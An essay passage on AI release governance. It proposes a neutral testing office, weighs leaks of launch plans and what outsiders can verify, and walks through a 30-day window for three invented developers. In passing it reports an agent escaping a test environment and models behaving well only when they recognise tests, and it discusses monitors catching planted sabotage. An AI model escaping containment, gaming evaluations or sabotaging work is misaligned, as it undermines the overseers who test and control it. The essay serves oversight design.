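Each developer would send its expected release date to a small team with no financial ties to any developer. The team would tell that developer only when its own testing starts, which tests will be run and, later, the results. If testers found a danger that might affect other models, the team would describe it to everyone without naming the developer or giving its release date. Staff would need a separate computer account for each developer, and the team would need to record who opened which file and bar staff from taking a job with a developer for perhaps a year after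 leaving.

Confidentiality alone isn't enough to keep developers from learning each other's release plans. The American testing framework of August 2026 includes it, according to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026). But an official can keep every document secret and still reveal a rival's plans by telling a company that the testers are busy until the 31st.

Totals can also reveal plans. If the body announces that it will finish testing two models in April, a developer that owns one of them knows that one rival is close to a launch. American competition agencies used to regard exchanges of price and cost data in health care as safe if a third party collected the figures, the figures were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed, none with more than a quarter of the total. The agencies withdrew that guidance in 2023, but it remains a useful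 rule of thumb. An exchange among only three AI developers would not meet it, and launch plans from three months ago are useless for scheduling tests. The body should therefore publish no totals until after the launches.

The industry already has a shared organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. It mainly develops methods and common practices for safety work, and it doesn't approve launches. One of its technical reports describes a test in which novices carry out part of a simulated biological attack with and without a model's help, to measure how much the model improves their chances. Its members also agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities.

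The Forum would be a sensible place to agree on test methods, since its members know the most about them, but launch plans would be better kept elsewhere because those same members fund and govern it. Hanley and Rao present their structure for safety talks as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington", which suggests they would eventually want the government in charge. A government body has weaknesses, including political pressure, but it doesn't sell a competing model.

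### What can inspectors check from outside?

Outsiders can verify a promise about launches much more easily than a promise about development.

| Promise | Evidence available outside | Evidence that requires inside access |
|---|---|---|
| To wait 30 days before launch | Launch date | Date when testers received the finished model |
| To publish accurate test results | The same tests, repeated on the released model | Tests on the version without safeguards |
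| To release the same model that testers saw | Very little for a hosted model | A comparison with the weights on the company's servers |
| To stay within a perplexity limit | Scores for open-weight models only | The model before reinforcement learning, with its data and training method |
| To slow or stop training | Almost none | Training logs and records of chip use |
| To keep no stronger model in-house | Leaks and voluntary disclosures | A full list of internal models and who uses them |

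An inspector can check that a company releases the model it submitted by computing a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes. Developers often compress a model before offering it to customers, which also changes the fingerprint, so they would have to submit the compressed version for testing.

A developer can pause training without any public sign of it. OpenAI says it stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". It also launched models at the beginning and end of that month, so nobody could have inferred the pause from its releases. An inspector with the company's chip records could probably confirm the pause, since a large pre-training run occupies a vast number of chips for weeks. Reinforcement learning would be harder to detect because the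 model spends much of that stage generating answers, as it does when serving customers.

The promises that are easiest to verify also restrict developers the least. Larsen and colleagues warn that delayed launches create an "overhang" of capabilities that a company has but hasn't released. A limit on perplexity creates a different overhang, because researchers keep finding better training methods that they can't yet use at full scale. A rival could steal those methods, or the company could use them all at once when the limit ends.

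### Who can end a delay?

Rivals shouldn't vote on when a delay ends, since a company still finishing its own model gains from every extra week a competitor waits. The safest rule for a waiting period before launch is a fixed end date. The developer could launch on that day unless the testers had found a failure and explained it in writing, and it could appeal their finding to someone outside the testing team.

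A capability limit can't have a fixed end date if its purpose is to wait for better safety methods. Pachocki's milestone would have to be precise enough for an outsider to judge. The developers might agree, for example, that a new monitor must catch 95 of 100 acts of sabotage planted by testers. Without a number like that, they would have a strong incentive to decide that their monitors were good enough.

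The milestone could also be unreachable. The limit would then last until a company broke it, and the overhang would keep growing. Larsen and colleagues argue that the time gained could still be worthwhile, and that lifting the limit gradually would avoid a sudden jump.

### Developers who stay out

OpenAI argues that shared rules are necessary because careful developers would otherwise fall behind. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed the call, but no developer paused. Felstead argues that this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

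The accord doesn't solve this problem. Trump called it morally binding, which in practice means a company can leave without a penalty, and no Chinese developer signed it. The supervising body couldn't force an outsider to wait unless a law gave it that power. But it could test an outsider's model on the day of its release, and wouldn't need permission if the weights were public. If the model matched those of the waiting developers, the body could end their delay, so staying out would gain a company a few days at most. Governments could also refuse to buy models that hadn't passed the tests. Developers would be unwise to organise a boycott themselves, because competition law applies to that too.

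### A 30-day window for three developers

Suppose a public testing office runs a 30-day window in 2027 for three invented developers. Alder is the largest and launches six models a year, Birch is somewhat smaller, and Cedar is a newcomer with two launches a year. Thirty days is the maximum in the American testing scheme, and PPC Land reported that the White House cut it from 90 days after pushback from the industry and David Sacks.

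| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives notice | 15 February | 22 February | 8 March |
| Hands over the finished model | 1 March | 8 March | 22 March |
| May launch if the model passes | 31 March | 7 April | 21 April |
| Actually launches | 31 March | 14 April | 21 April |

Each developer gives two weeks' notice so that the office can prepare. The first leak could happen at this stage if the office had only two testing teams. It would have to tell Cedar to wait until 31 March, when the team testing Alder's model becomes free. Cedar would learn that two rivals had models in testing and that one of them could launch that day. Cedar's own launch would also slip to 30 April. The office avoids both problems by keeping one team for each developer, which is expensive because even Alder's team is busy for only about 180 days a year, and Cedar's for 60.

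On 1 March Alder hands over its model, and the office records the fingerprint so that Alder can't swap in a better version on day 29. Any change restarts the 30 days, except a safety fix, which needs a two-week retest.

Alder could also pass the tests with a model that behaves well only when it recognises them. Alder might not intend this, since Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when people are testing them. The testers therefore need to see the model's written reasoning and give it tasks that look like ordinary work. They also need expertise, and most people who have it work for large developers. If the office borrowed two engineers from Alder, its tests might come to resemble the ones that Alder's models already pass.

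On 25 March, Birch's model helps a tester break into a simulated bank network, which counts as a failure. The office sends Alder and Cedar the test so they can check their own models. Alder knows that its model didn't prompt the warning, so the failure must be Birch's or Cedar's. If Alder has heard rumours that Birch was about to launch, it can guess that the launch will be late and keep its prices high for another fortnight. The office could hide the source by also regularly sending out new tests from its own research, but it can't make the warning useless to competitors without delaying it.

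Birch submits a repaired model on 31 March and launches it on 14 April. Alder's model passes on 31 March and launches the same day. The rules could favour Alder most by letting it wait instead. Suppose a pass is valid for 60 days. With six models a year, Alder could hold an approved model in reserve for up to 360 days and launch within an hour of any rival. Cedar could do this for at most 120 days, and the rest of the time it would need a month to respond. If a pass were valid for only 14 days, the figures would fall to 84 and 28 days, but companies would feel pressure to launch before it expired.

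Alder might also avoid the window by opening an untested model to 5,000 customers and calling it a limited preview. The rules would need to cap the number of preview users, and the office would have to count customers who get access through cloud companies.

After each launch, the office publishes the dates on which it received and cleared the model. Publishing them earlier would give competitors up to a month's warning. Anyone can use the dates to check that the developer waited 30 days, and a competition authority can see whether Alder held back an approved model until Birch was ready.
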